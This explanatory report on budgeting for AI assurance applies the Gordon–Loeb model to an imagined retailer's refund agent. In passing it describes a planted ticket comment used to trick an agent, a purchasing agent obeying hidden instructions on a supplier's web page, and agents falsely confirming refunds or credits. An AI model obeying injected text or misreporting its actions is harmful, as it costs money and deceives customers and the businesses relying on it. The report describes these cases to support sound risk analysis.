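# How much organisations should spend on AI assurance when its benefits are hard to measure

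## What AI assurance is and why its return is hard to see

*Introduction to AI Assurance*, from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (2024), describes AI assurance as work that "measures, evaluates and communicates the trustworthiness of AI systems", that is, whether they behave as they should. Measuring means gathering data on how a system functions. Evaluating means assessing its risks, for instance by comparing the data with a standard or a regulator's guideline. Communicating means sharing the findings with the people who have to rely on the system, in a report, a dashboard or perhaps one day a certificate. A later official definition, in BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI*, is slightly wider and covers whether systems are "trustworthy, safe, secure and working as intended". The term "assurance" comes from accountancy and was used in cyber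 security and quality management before it was applied to AI.

Organisations that build or use AI have to decide how much to spend on AI assurance. This is hard because the benefit is harm that does not happen, which does not appear in their accounts.

### Testing, red-teaming and monitoring

The Department's list of assurance techniques ranges from impact assessments and bias audits to formal verification (mathematical proof that a system meets a requirement). Testing, red-teaming and monitoring deal most directly with what a system does. Suppose an online retailer puts an AI agent on its support desk. The agent reads customers' messages, looks up their orders and can issue refunds on its own.

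Testing means running the agent on prepared cases and scoring the results. Several public tests closely resemble this retailer's support desk. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) covers one of them, τ-bench. In it, a simulated customer talks to an agent that must follow policy rules and can change bookings, orders and refunds in a database. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) has six tasks from an e-commerce company's support desk. In one, the customer demands far more than the small goodwill credit the agent may offer, and anything larger needs an approval that does not exist. The agent fails if it promises the refund or falsely claims to have passed the request to Finance.

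Red-teaming means that people or programs deliberately try to make the system fail. NIST's *artificial intelligence red-teaming*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute, defines it as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities". At the retailer, a red-teamer might plant a comment in a support ticket, claiming that a staff member has already agreed to a full refund, then check whether the agent accepts the claim. The e-commerce benchmark contains a planted comment of this kind. Red-teaming therefore overlaps with testing, because a trick becomes a test case once somebody writes it down and scores it. CISA's *AI Red Teaming*, from the US cyber security agency, classes red-teaming as a subset of testing. CSET's *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean*, from a Georgetown University research centre, argues that confusing the two causes practical problems, because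 a rule that demands "red-teaming" without defining it lets companies decide for themselves what it requires.

Monitoring means watching the agent in use so that staff can notice and stop failures. The retailer could set an alarm for an unusual number of refunds in an hour, have someone read a sample of conversations each day, or hold every refund above $200 for a person to approve. Monitoring covers what real customers write, which people preparing test cases will only partly predict. It also catches changes over time. Under *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, a testing framework for UK public bodies, teams retest a model whenever it or its data changes and keep watching the live system for drift.

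### Who pays, and for what

The developer builds the model, and the deployer, which in the example is the retailer, puts it to use. Both have to pay for assurance because each knows things the other does not. A developer can test a model's general conduct and spread the cost over everyone who buys it, but it does not know this retailer's refund limits or which tools the retailer has connected. In another of the e-commerce tasks, a user asks the agent to issue a credit and confirm it to the customer, but no connected tool can issue credits, so any confirmation is false. Only someone who knows how the retailer has set up its agent can write that test.

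When a failure reaches a customer, the deployer is likely to have to pay. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline's website chatbot had told Jake Moffatt that a traveller could claim a bereavement fare after buying the ticket, which the airline's policy did not allow. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot said. The tribunal disagreed because the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, of which C$650.88 was damages and the rest interest and fees. The decision does not mention who built the chatbot, so it leaves open whether the airline could recover the money from a supplier. Developers have some duties too. EN 304 223, a standard discussed in a UK minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), sets baseline security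 requirements for both developers and deployers.

An assurance budget has more in it than testers' fees:

- **Staff.** People write the cases, read the conversations and decide what counts as a failure. Automatic grading still needs them. When Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CXBench*, built a test of 120 customer-service tasks with a language model as one of the graders, five senior software-engineering experts worked on that grader, and one of them annotated 120 recorded conversations to check it.
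- **Compute.** In a test like that one, a model plays the customer and another grades the result, on top of the agent itself, so a thousand test conversations use more computing than a thousand real ones.
- **Outside testers.** Karner, Knack and colleagues (2026), in *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security*, found that organisations with strong technical staff mostly test in-house and the others lean on contractors. British police, for example, outsourced accuracy and bias tests of live facial recognition to the National Physical Laboratory.
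- **Tools.** These include software that logs what the agent does, raises alarms and runs the test cases.
- **Delayed or restricted use.** This cost never arrives as an invoice, which makes it easy to leave out.

Delay can cost more than the rest of assurance. If the agent saves the retailer $30,000 a month in support work, holding it back for two months of checks costs $60,000 on top of the testers' fees. Formal checks can take much longer. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) cites the Common Criteria, a security certification scheme in which approval took six months to a year on average and many firms opted out because of the expense. Restrictions also reduce the agent's value. In the default mode of CXBench, the agent may only draft an action, and separate software submits it once the customer has confirmed the details. This is safer, but it makes the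 agent slower and a bit less useful. The most extreme restriction is to switch the agent off. *Another AI Agent Taken Offline for Lying to a Customer* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the toilet-paper company Who Gives A Crap did this after its agent wrongly confirmed to a customer that a subscription price would more than double. One of Karner and colleagues' interviewees said parts of the defence world see assurance as "standing still and thinking about the problem", and so as less valuable than delivery. That is partly a complaint about culture, but the delay does cost money.

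### Expected loss and the marginal rule

Say the retailer believes that, with no assurance at all, its agent has a 20% chance in any year of a serious failure. The agent grants refunds outside the policy for days before anyone notices, say, and the lost money, the clean-up and the angry customers together cost $2 million. The expected loss is the failure probability multiplied by the loss:

0.20 × $2,000,000 = $400,000 a year.

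Each year will cost either nothing or $2 million, and $400,000 is the average over many such years. The figures are invented, but they show how a budget-holder should reason.

It is tempting to conclude that any budget under $400,000 is worth it. That is wrong, because the first checks remove the most risk and later ones remove less. The rule is to keep spending until the next dollar saves exactly one dollar of expected loss, and to stop there. Suppose that the retailer's failure probability falls like this as its yearly spending rises, with spending taken to include every item in the list above:

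| Yearly spending | Failure probability | Expected loss | Saved by the last $50,000 | Spending plus expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 20% | $400,000 | – | $400,000 |
| $50,000 | 13.3% | $267,000 | $133,000 | $317,000 |
| $100,000 | 10% | $200,000 | $67,000 | $300,000 |
| $150,000 | 8% | $160,000 | $40,000 | $310,000 |

The second $50,000 is worth spending because it saves $67,000, but the third saves only $40,000. The best budget is therefore $100,000, a quarter of the expected loss. This leaves a one-in-ten chance of disaster each year, which the retailer accepts because reducing it further would cost more than it would save. The average return would hide this, because a $150,000 budget still cuts the expected loss by $240,000, even though the last $50,000 saves less than it costs. The Gordon–Loeb model (2002) expresses the same rule as a formula.

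All of this depends on the second column, and the retailer has no way to look it up.

### Three obstacles to measuring the return

When assurance works, it prevents incidents, but in most years there would have been none anyway. The retailer has an 80% chance of getting through a year unharmed without assurance, and a 90% chance if it spends $100,000. A year without harm is therefore only 1.125 times as likely if the spending works as if it does nothing, so it is almost no evidence that the spending works. Ten such years in a row would have a probability of about 35% if the spending works and 11% if it does nothing. That is better evidence but still weak, and the retailer will have replaced the model, and probably the refund policy, long before the ten years are up.

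An organisation that sees no AI failures may still be having them. *Counting the Costs* (Scott, 2025), a study of how badly governments measure cyber security, lists silent failures and underreporting among the reasons why data on harm are poor. An AI support agent can also fail for a long time without anyone noticing. Air Canada's chatbot gave Moffatt wrong advice in November 2022. The following February, after Moffatt had emailed a screenshot, an airline representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words". Other passengers could have had the same answer, paid the full fare and never complained.

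Comparing organisations that spend a lot on assurance with those that spend little can be misleading, because organisations with riskier systems have good reason to spend more, and those that have just had a bad failure tend to raise their budgets. Spending and incidents can therefore rise together even where the spending works. Suppose the retailer spends $100,000 a year and has a 10% chance of failure, while a shop whose chatbot only gives out opening hours spends nothing and has a 2% chance of serious trouble. The retailer fails five times as often as the shop, but the comparison doesn't show that without the spending it would fail ten times as often. Monitoring also distorts the comparison, because an organisation that starts to look for failures will find some, so its record gets worse in the year its protection gets better. Any statistical evidence that protection works has to account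 for these effects.

Testing and red-teaming find faults but don't remove them. If a red-teamer reports that the agent believes planted comments, the probability of failure stays the same until somebody caps the refunds, rewrites the instructions, requires a person's approval or delays the launch. *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI* gives this job to senior owners and governance boards, who make go/no-go decisions on the evidence. An organisation that has already promised a launch date, and would go ahead whatever the result, gets almost nothing for its testing money except perhaps a defence in court. Monitoring can lower the loss by itself if the retailer sets it up to block large refunds, but not if it only sends alerts to an inbox nobody reads.

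### What security economics has to offer

Security economics studies security failures as problems of incentives and information as well as technology. Moore (2024), in *Security Economics*, traces it to Ross Anderson's work in 2001 and a first workshop in 2002. Its practitioners met the measurement problems above long before they arose for AI agents. Scott recalls the questions in a conversation that Dan Geer, a security specialist, imagined in 2003 with a firm's head of security. They were how secure the firm is, whether it is better off than a year ago, whether it spends the right amount and how it compares with its peers. In 2024, when US auditors criticised the national cyber strategy for its lack of outcome measures, the office responsible replied that "such measures do not currently exist in the cybersecurity field in general". AI assurance can therefore draw on two decades of work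 in security, but that work has not yet produced a finished method.

AI assurance closely resembles security where losses are rare and organisations keep them private. In Moore's account of security, firms that suffer an attack prefer not to disclose it, so other firms cannot easily estimate how likely an incident is or what it would cost. This applies equally to firms that deploy AI.

The comparison is also close where quality is hidden. Moore uses the economist George Akerlof's example of a town with ten good used cars worth $2,000 each and ten bad ones worth $1,000. Buyers cannot tell them apart and will not pay extra for a good one, so the owners of good cars keep them and only the bad ones sell. Software buyers face the same problem because they can see the price and the interface but not the security. Even a careful buyer can miss the faults in an AI agent. Yu and colleagues ran seven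 models through their 120 tasks, 840 runs in all, and scored separately whether the agent reached the right result and whether it followed the required process, such as giving a legally required notice. The result was right in 69.3% of runs, but both the result and the process were right in only 13.8%. The grading is strict, since a run fails if it misses even one small item, and a failed run does not prove that a law was broken. Still, a company that checked only the result, such as whether its agent had filed a dispute correctly, would have been satisfied with most of these runs. Assurance services can also have hidden faults, and the UK government says the quality of services in its own £1 billion assurance market is "currently unclear".

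The comparison with security is weaker where there is no attacker, and many AI failures have none. Moffatt and the Who Gives A Crap customer, who had received an email with a typo in it, both asked honest questions. In OECD's *BMW Toronto AI Chatbot Offers Incorrect Buy-Back Price, Causing Customer Harm* (2026), the chatbot got a car's buy-back price wrong, and the dealership honoured the offer. Part of the measurement is easier in such cases than in security, because honest customers do not adapt their questions to the defences as attackers do. If the retailer reads 1,000 randomly chosen conversations and finds five false promises, it has a fair estimate of the error rate, about one in 200, which should hold until the model, the policy or the mix of customers changes. The sample is much less useful for estimating the risk of a rare $2 million failure, which will almost certainly not appear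 in it. A refund agent also attracts people who want money they are not owed. The security literature applies to them nearly unchanged, because a customer who learns that one planted comment fails will try another wording.

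## Calculating a spending level with the Gordon–Loeb model

In *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (2002), Gordon and Loeb turned the rule behind the retailer's table (spend until the next dollar saves only a dollar) into a formula. They modelled a firm protecting a set of information, such as a customer list, but noted that the model could also guide the protection of other assets. An AI agent that might fail is one such asset.

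### The model

The model's two inputs are the loss from a failure, L, and the yearly probability of a failure, v, if the firm spends no more than it does now. Gordon and Loeb split the chance of a breach into the chance of an attack and the chance that the attack succeeds, and they include the first in L. Many AI failures have no attacker, so it is simpler to put the whole probability into v. The expected loss, vL, is the same either way.

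The firm then spends an additional amount z, and S(z,v) is the failure probability that remains. Gordon and Loeb assume three things about it:

- A system that cannot fail still cannot fail after any amount of spending, so S(z,0) = 0.
- Spending nothing changes nothing, so S(0,v) = v.
- Each further dollar lowers the probability, but by less than the dollar before it. Enough money brings the probability as close to zero as the firm likes, though never to zero.

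The yearly net benefit is the fall in expected loss minus the spending:

[v − S(z,v)]L − z

It is largest where

−S_z(z,v) × L = 1.

Here S_z is the rate at which the failure probability changes as spending rises, which is negative because spending lowers the probability. The left side is the money that the last dollar saves, and the right side is that dollar. If even the first dollar saves less than a dollar, the best spending level z is zero.

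To get a figure out of this, the firm needs a formula for S. Gordon and Loeb worked out two:

- Class I: S = v/(αz + 1)^β, with α > 0 and β ≥ 1. The best spending is [(αβvL)^(1/(β+1)) − 1]/α.
- Class II: S = v^(αz+1), with α > 0. The best spending is ln(1/(−αvL ln v))/(α ln v).

In both classes, α measures how productive spending is. In class I with β = 1, spending 1/α dollars halves the failure probability, 2/α dollars cuts it to a third of its original value, and 3/α dollars cuts it to a quarter. In class II, every 1/α dollars multiplies the probability by its initial value, v, which reduces it by 80% when v is 20% but by only 5% when v is 95%.

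In class II, with α at 1 per $100,000 and a loss of $400,000, Gordon and Loeb found that spending pays only if v lies between about 0.1 and 0.7. Below that range the system is already safe enough, and above it protection costs too much for what it achieves. Their example of information too vulnerable to be worth protecting is a firm's plan to sell a business unit, which too many people could leak. A public chatbot that thousands of users try to embarrass may be similar, since blocking one trick barely changes the chance that somebody finds another. In class I the best level of spending always rises with v, so whether the most vulnerable system should get the most money depends on which formula is more accurate.

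### The running example

Suppose the retailer's support agent now serves business customers too, and a serious failure would cost $10 million instead of $2 million. The failure probability is still 20% a year, so the expected loss is $2 million a year. Spending reduces the probability as before (class I, β = 1 and α = 1 per $100,000), so the first $100,000 a year halves it to 10%. The rest of the example uses these numbers.

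With β = 1, the last dollar saves αvL/(αz + 1)². Setting this equal to 1 gives

αz + 1 = √(αvL), so z = (√(αvL) − 1)/α.

Here αvL is $2,000,000/$100,000 = 20, and its square root is about 4.47. The best spending level is 3.47 × $100,000, or about $347,000 a year, which is 17% of the initial expected loss. This spending reduces the failure probability from 20% to about 4.5% and the expected loss to about $447,000. Spending and remaining expected loss total $794,000, compared with an expected loss of $2 million with no spending.

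The step-by-step method behind the retailer's first table comes close to this without calculus. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (Gordon, Loeb and Zhou, 2016) applies it to an imaginary appliance maker's databases in steps of $1 million. If the retailer uses steps of $100,000, the first saves $1 million, the second $333,000 and the third $167,000. The fourth saves exactly the $100,000 it costs, and the fifth would save only $67,000. So the retailer should stop at $300,000 or $400,000, either of which costs only about $6,000 a year more than the exact optimum.

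The loss is five times what it was in the first version of the example, but the best budget is only about three and a half times the original $100,000, because it depends on the square root of the loss. As the potential loss grows, the retailer should spend more money but a smaller share of the expected loss.

The choice of formula also matters, but it affects the remaining risk more than the budget. Suppose the failure probability follows the class II formula instead, with α set so that the first $100,000 still halves it. Every further $100,000 then halves it again. The best budget rises by only 9%, to $379,000, but the remaining expected loss falls from $447,000 to $144,000. After spending its first $100,000, the retailer could not tell which formula applied.

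### The 37% ceiling

Gordon and Loeb's best-known result is that for both classes the best spending never exceeds 1/e of the expected loss, or about 37%. For class I this takes only a few lines. Write u for αz + 1. At the best budget, u^(β+1) = αβvL, so the share of the expected loss that the firm spends is

z/(vL) = β(u − 1)/u^(β+1).

This is largest when u = (β + 1)/β, where it equals

(β/(β + 1))^(β+1).

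The largest share is 25% with β = 1, 30% with β = 2 and 35% with β = 10, and it approaches 1/e as β grows. The limit for class II is also 1/e.

The retailer's optimal budget is below the 37% ceiling. If it spent the full 37%, or $736,000, the last dollar would save about 29 cents. Spending and remaining loss would total $975,000, which is $181,000 a year worse than the optimum.

Most firms should spend well below the ceiling, and how far below depends on how much each dollar reduces their risk. The table varies only this productivity of spending, keeping the retailer's $2 million expected loss and β = 1.

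| Spending that halves the failure probability (1/α) | αvL | Best spending | Share of expected loss | Expected loss that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4,000,000 | 0.5 | $0 | 0% | $2,000,000 |
| $2,000,000 | 1 | $0 | 0% | $2,000,000 |
| $1,000,000 | 2 | $414,000 | 21% | $1,414,000 |
| $500,000 | 4 | $500,000 | 25% | $1,000,000 |
| $100,000 | 20 | $347,000 | 17% | $447,000 |
| $20,000 | 100 | $180,000 | 9% | $200,000 |

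If αvL is 1 or less, even the first dollar saves no more than a dollar, so the retailer should spend nothing and accept the risk. As spending becomes more productive, the best budget rises to a peak and then falls, because effective protection needs less money. A low budget can therefore mean either that protection works very well or that it hardly works at all. A firm whose best budget is near the ceiling has only moderately effective protection. In the $500,000 row, the retailer spends a quarter of its expected loss and half the risk remains.

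### What the model leaves out

Gordon and Loeb's model covers a single period, in which the firm buys protection once and either suffers the loss or avoids it. The model therefore leaves out learning and protection that wears out. The firm is also risk-neutral, so it cares only about averages. In Gordon and Loeb's example, it is indifferent between an even chance of gaining $200,000 or losing $100,000 and an even chance of gaining $40,000 or $60,000, because both average $50,000. Risk neutrality is reasonable for the retailer if it can absorb a $10 million loss. Gordon and Loeb exclude catastrophic losses because a firm may not be risk-neutral about them. The firm also counts only its own losses, not those of its customers or anyone else.

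The firm has to know v, L and the shape of S, but Gordon and Loeb admit there is no simple procedure for finding the probabilities. For AI agents, α is probably the hardest input to estimate, because the firm would have to know how much safer the next $100,000 of testing would make the agent.

Two further assumptions matter more for the 37% ceiling. The first is that returns diminish smoothly from the first dollar, with no fixed cost before anything works. Gordon and Loeb justify this by treating z as an addition to existing protection, such as a few more hours from staff who already handle security. The ceiling therefore applies to the additional money, not to a whole assurance budget, unless the firm estimates v as if it had no assurance. The second assumption is that the threat is fixed, so spending does not change how often anyone attacks.

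### Where the ceiling holds and where it fails

In 2002 Gordon and Loeb left open whether the ceiling applies to every function that meets their three assumptions. Willemson (2006), in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, showed that it does not, using functions of the form

S = v(1 − z/b)^k,

where b is the price of removing the risk completely. With k just above 2, the best spending can come close to 50% of the expected loss. For the retailer this would happen if $2 million a year removed the risk entirely. The best budget would then be about $1 million, and a quarter of the risk would remain. Willemson had to adjust the tail of the curve to meet Gordon and Loeb's assumptions exactly, because they do not allow the probability to reach zero. By also dropping a technical requirement (that the second derivative be continuous), Willemson got examples arbitrarily close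 to 100%.

The problem is that Gordon and Loeb assume diminishing returns only in percentage points of risk removed. On Willemson's curve, each dollar removes fewer percentage points than the one before, but a growing fraction of the remaining risk. Halfway to b, a dollar removes twice the fraction that the first dollar did. So it can be worth continuing to spend even when little risk remains.

Lelarge (2012), in *Coordination in Network Security Games*, proved that the ceiling holds if each further dollar removes the same fraction of the remaining risk as the dollar before it, or a smaller one. This condition is called log-convexity because the logarithm of S is a convex function of spending. Ebel and Mitra (2023), in *Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity and their Optimal Investment Decisions*, credit Baryshnikov (2012), in *IT Security Investment and Gordon-Loeb's 1/e Rule*, with an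 independent proof. They also note that both of Gordon and Loeb's classes meet the condition.

Lelarge's argument starts with R, the expected loss that remains at the best budget z. At that budget, one more dollar of spending reduces the expected loss by one dollar, which is a fraction 1/R of what remains. If every earlier dollar removed at least that fraction of the loss remaining at the time, the expected loss before any spending, vL, must have been at least R × e^(z/R). The best budget as a share of that loss, z/(vL), is then at most (z/R) × e^(−z/R), which cannot exceed 1/e because y × e^(−y) is at most 1/e for any y.

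Lelarge also explains why the condition is often plausible. If a firm can buy several independent protections, each of which cuts the failure probability by its own factor, it will first buy those with the biggest cut per dollar. Later ones remove a smaller fraction per dollar. This reasoning assumes the firm can buy a fraction of a protection.

Overlap between protections is mostly harmless in this calculation. If the retailer builds its test cases and its monitoring alarms from the same list of known failures, the second purchase achieves less than it would alone, so returns diminish faster. Protections that work only together are a problem, because the second purchase can remove more risk than the first. A red-team report that nobody acts on removes no risk, and engineers with time for repairs but no list of faults remove little, but buying both may remove most of the risk.

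Hausken (2006), in *Returns to information security investment*, had already exceeded the ceiling with functions of this kind, in which returns rise at first and diminish only later. According to Ebel and Mitra's summary, this produced four types of best policy, where Gordon and Loeb had found two. Willemson objected that Hausken's functions departed a long way from the original assumptions. That is true, but it mainly matters for deciding whose theorem failed. A budget-holder needs to know whether the returns on the available spending follow Hausken's curves or Gordon and Loeb's.

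### Spending that comes in lumps

The simplest exception to the ceiling is protection that does nothing until it is complete. Suppose the retailer can buy only one programme, which costs $1.5 million and removes 90% of the $2 million expected loss. It might consist of a system that logs every action by the agent, a control that can block those actions, and a trained team on call to use that control. The programme reduces the expected loss by $1.8 million, so the retailer is $300,000 better off. The spending is 75% of the expected loss, about twice the ceiling.

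Applying the 37% rule here would lead a manager to reject a good investment. Spending only the $736,000 the rule allows would be even worse, because an unfinished programme saves nothing. When a programme has to be finished to work, the test is whether its total saving exceeds its total cost.

The programme is worth buying only if no cheaper option removes most of the expected loss. If the retailer can also buy protection in small amounts on the earlier curve, it should spend the $347,000 first, which leaves $447,000 of expected loss. The programme would then save about $402,000 but cost $1.5 million, so the retailer should not buy it.

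Many budgets combine a fixed cost with spending that can be adjusted freely. Gordon and Loeb note in a footnote that a fixed cost F raises the best total spend, as a share of the expected loss, by F/(vL). If the retailer needs a $200,000 test environment before it can run any cases, the best total is $547,000, or 27% of the expected loss. A $600,000 environment raises the share to 47% and is still worth paying for. If the fixed cost exceeds about $1.2 million, it outweighs the gain, and the retailer should spend nothing.

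### Attackers who respond

Ebel and Mitra dropped the assumption of a fixed threat. In their model, the defender spends first, then attackers see how weak the system is and keep trying until another attempt would cost more than it is likely to gain them. They concluded that the defender's best spending level is generally well above what the Gordon–Loeb formula gives.

In Ebel and Mitra's example, each attempt has a 75% chance of breaching the system. A breach costs the defender 10 and earns the attacker 10, and each attempt costs the attacker 1. As the defender's spending rises from 0 to 2.15, the attacker makes more attempts to offset the lower odds. Beyond 2.15 the attacker makes fewer, and at 6.88, which Ebel and Mitra call the "Price of Deterrence", the attacker gives up. With class I, β = 1 and α = 1, the Gordon–Loeb formula gives a budget of only 1.74. The defender's total cost is lowest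 at 6.88, which is about 74% of the expected loss with no spending. The failure probability function is one of Gordon and Loeb's own, so their ceiling fails here only because the attacker can be deterred.

This applies to customers who try to trick a refund agent for money, but not to honest ones. In the model, reducing the payoff from a successful trick can also be cheaper than perfecting the agent. If the retailer in Ebel and Mitra's example could halve that payoff, perhaps by lowering the limit on automatic refunds, the price of deterrence would fall from 6.88 to 3.14.

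### Versions with time and with thresholds

Gordon and Loeb still advise that spending generally should not exceed 37% of the expected loss, according to Maryland Smith Research's *Smith Researchers Produce New Framework for Smarter Cybersecurity Budgeting* (2026), which describes their new paper with Lei Zhou. They acknowledge that the model is static and recommend updating the attack probability, the loss and the productivity of spending as new information comes in.

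*A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues, 2025) adds time to the model. Each attack temporarily raises the chance of another, so attacks come in bursts, and protection loses value at a rate of 20% a year. The paper's example organisation faces about 60 attacks a year and loses $10,000 on average in each successful one. Without further spending it would lose about $395,000 a year. It would lose about $142,000 under the best policy, which raises spending during bursts of attacks and lowers it in quiet periods.

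Reacting this way was worth up to 15% more than the best constant rate of spending if the organisation started with almost no protection, but only 2.6% more if it started with a lot. Callegaro and colleagues also compared the best policy with one that ignored bursts. When the simpler policy used the right average number of attacks, it did only 0.04% to 0.6% worse for an organisation starting from nothing. When it used too low an average, it did 7.6% to 11.4% worse. So for a firm that cares only about averages, getting the yearly rate of attacks right matters far more than modelling their timing. AI failures may well cluster too, for example after a model update or when a trick spreads online, but the retailer can probably leave this out of its first calculation.

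Their treatment of ageing matters more for AI. When protection wears out faster, the optimal level of spending falls because each dollar buys less. Test cases written for one version of an agent may lose much of their value when the retailer replaces the model. A firm that changes models every few months should therefore prefer protection that still works after the change, such as refund limits.

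Outside pressure can also make spending jump. Kanai and Matsuura (2026), in *Analyzing Investment Incentives under METI's New Rating System*, adapted the model to a planned Japanese scheme that will rate companies' security from three to five stars. A firm that reaches a rating gains access to more customers and deters some attackers, but partial progress towards a rating brings neither benefit. In their simulation the expected loss is 250,000 (in unnamed units), and a firm under no outside pressure would spend about 39,000. The three ratings cost 60,000, 75,000 and 105,000. The firm's best choice jumps to three stars once about 11% of the market has adopted the scheme, and jumps again at about 66% and 98%.

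The five-star budget is 42% of the expected loss, so it also exceeds the ceiling, although part of the money goes towards winning sales rather than improving safety. Kanai and Matsuura found that making the lowest rating cheaper can backfire. When they cut its price from 60,000 to 50,000, firms joined earlier but never moved up to a higher rating, even with the whole market in the scheme. The pair chose these numbers to make the ratings compete with one another, so they are only illustrative. But if large buyers start to demand a certificate for AI agents, its price could easily affect the retailer's budget more than the Gordon–Loeb formula does.

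### A third of expected harm for AI agents

Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, apply the ceiling to AI agents. They argue that the budget for controls, including human review, automatic cut-offs and records of the agent's actions, should not exceed a third of the expected harm. "A programme that spends more is over-insuring," they write. They cite Gordon and Loeb's result but offer no data on agents.

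The claim holds up well for one important kind of control, periodic review. Their example is a purchasing agent that may place orders of up to 50,000 rupees. A supplier's web page contains hidden instructions to ignore a rival, and the agent places forty orders at 20% above the market price before the monthly review. If orders come at a steady rate and a review stops the problem at once, doubling the number of reviews halves the number of bad orders. This is class I with β = 1, where the best spending on extra reviews never exceeds 25% of the expected loss.

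Suppose that the forty orders waste 333,000 rupees, that such a page turns up in three months out of ten, and that a review costs 2,000 rupees. The expected loss is about 100,000 rupees a month. The best number of reviews is about seven a month. The six extra reviews cost 12,000 rupees, or 12% of the expected loss, so spending a third of the expected loss would be far too much.

The claim does worse when a person has to approve individual actions. Darapaneni and colleagues model this case a few pages earlier, with a formula for the cost per action when a share a of actions goes through without review:

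c(1 − a) + ha(1 + βa)

Here c is the cost of one review, h is the expected harm from one unreviewed action, and β (not the β of class I) measures how far errors spread. They set β at 1.5. For a medium-stakes agent, where h is 80% of c, they find that people should review about 92% of actions.

If reviewing a refund agent's action costs $5 and the harm from an unreviewed refund is $4, then with no reviews the harm comes to $10 per refund, because errors spread. The best policy spends about $4.58 per refund on reviews, or 46% of the expected harm. This exceeds the limit given by Darapaneni and colleagues, even though it follows from their own model, because each review removes the whole risk from one action and so the returns don't diminish in the way the limit requires. Obeying the limit would raise the total cost per refund only from about $4.96 to $5.33. But they acknowledge that nobody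 has estimated the formula's parameters for a real agent, so these figures are only illustrative.

The limit is least reliable for shared infrastructure. Automatic cut-offs and records of the agent's actions cost a lot before they provide any benefit, so they resemble the $1.5 million programme more than a few extra reviews. Darapaneni and colleagues point out that an organisation which cannot reconstruct what its agents did cannot know what controlling them is worth. If they are right, the organisation has to pay for the records before it can estimate the expected harm and set a limit at a third of it.

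## Estimating what an AI failure would cost

The Gordon–Loeb formula needs a figure for the loss, L, and so far the retailer has only assumed one, $10 million. Few AI failures have a published cost, so a budget-holder has to start from cyber incidents and then work out how the cost of an AI failure would differ. Insurers, researchers and security companies have been estimating the costs of cyber incidents for about twenty years.

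### Where cyber loss figures come from

Estimates of cyber losses rest on insurance claims, public records such as lawsuits and company filings, surveys, and share prices. CISA's *Cost of a Cyber Incident* (2020), a review of hundreds of publications, set the main figures for a single incident side by side. These are some of them:

| Source of the figures | Cases | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
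| Insurance claims, smaller firms (NetDiligence, 2019) | 2,003 | $178,000 | $48,000 |
| Insurance claims, large firms (NetDiligence, 2019) | 78 | $5.6 million | $1 million |
| Public records, US (RBS, 2018) | 252 | $14.3 million | $609,000 |
| Public records (Advisen data, 2020) | 1,900 | $19.1 million | $196,000 |
| Operational losses worldwide (SAS OpRisk, 2015) | 994 | $40.5 million | $1.9 million |
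| Survey of US firms (Ponemon Institute, 2019) | 64 | $8.2 million | not given |

The averages differ by a factor of more than 200, although every row describes the cost of a cyber incident to one organisation.

Much of the gap comes from which incidents each source includes. Advisen and RBS search public records, where large incidents are easier to find because the press covers them. Data breaches dominate these databases because US laws require firms to disclose them, while incidents that corrupt data or take a system offline often stay private. Insurance claims include many small incidents that the press would not report, but only from insured firms.

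The sources also count different things. Ponemon's survey includes lost customers and other opportunity costs. CISA assumed that these make up half of the total, so it cut the $8.2 million to $4.1 million. Survey results depend on what people inside the firm believe an incident cost. In 2018 the insurer Hiscox and the security company Kaspersky both surveyed firms with at least 1,000 employees. Hiscox reported an average cost of $107,000, and Kaspersky reported $1.63 million.

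Share prices avoid the problem of self-report because investors value the damage themselves. A company's share price often falls after it discloses an incident, then recovers. CISA is cautious about reading much into the recovery, because the studies follow a handful of large companies without a control group. A breach may also be a symptom of poor management that would have hurt the shares anyway. Woods and Böhme (2021) reviewed the empirical studies and found that cyber incidents are doing less damage to share prices over time.

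Woods and Böhme also concluded that cyber losses are not exceptional, in either typical or extreme cases. However, *Quantifying Cyber Risk* (2021), a summary by the Austrian research institute WIFO of a seminar Böhme gave, adds that studies disagree about the harm and that omitted variables and biased samples cast doubt on many results. Still, CISA found something similar when it added up the costs of 12 of the largest and best-known incidents. Nine cost the company less than 1% of its annual revenue. By comparison, US retailers lose between 1.4% and 1.9% of sales to theft and paperwork errors.

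Some of the people who publish loss figures also sell protection. CISA warns that sellers of tools for finding software weaknesses tend to overstate how likely and how severe the consequences of those weaknesses are.

### Why the average misleads

*IRIS 20/20 Xtreme*, a study of the Advisen data by the security research firm Cyentia, put the typical loss at about $200,000, close to what the economist Sasha Romanosky had found in an older edition of the same data. It also found that the losses fit a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the loss follows a bell curve. The larger the spread of that curve, σ, the further the largest losses exceed the typical one.

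Take a lognormal loss with a median of $200,000 and σ = 2.

- Mean: $200,000 × e^(σ²/2) = $200,000 × e² ≈ $1.48 million.
- 95th percentile: $200,000 × e^(1.645σ) ≈ $5.4 million.

The average AI incident costs seven times as much as the median one, and about 84% of incidents cost less than the average. The costliest 5% account for 64% of all the money lost. Because losses are so heavy-tailed, small samples give unreliable estimates of the average. A firm that collects 20 past incidents has a 36% chance of missing the costliest 5%. If it misses them, its calculated average will be around $560,000, well under half the true figure.

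The spread of losses matters even more than the median. A lognormal distribution needs σ of about 3 to match the Advisen median of $196,000 and average of $19.1 million. Raising σ from 2 to 3 leaves the median at $200,000 but lifts the mean to $18 million. Some statistical fits to cyber losses have tails so heavy that they have no finite mean, so the average keeps rising as more incidents come in.

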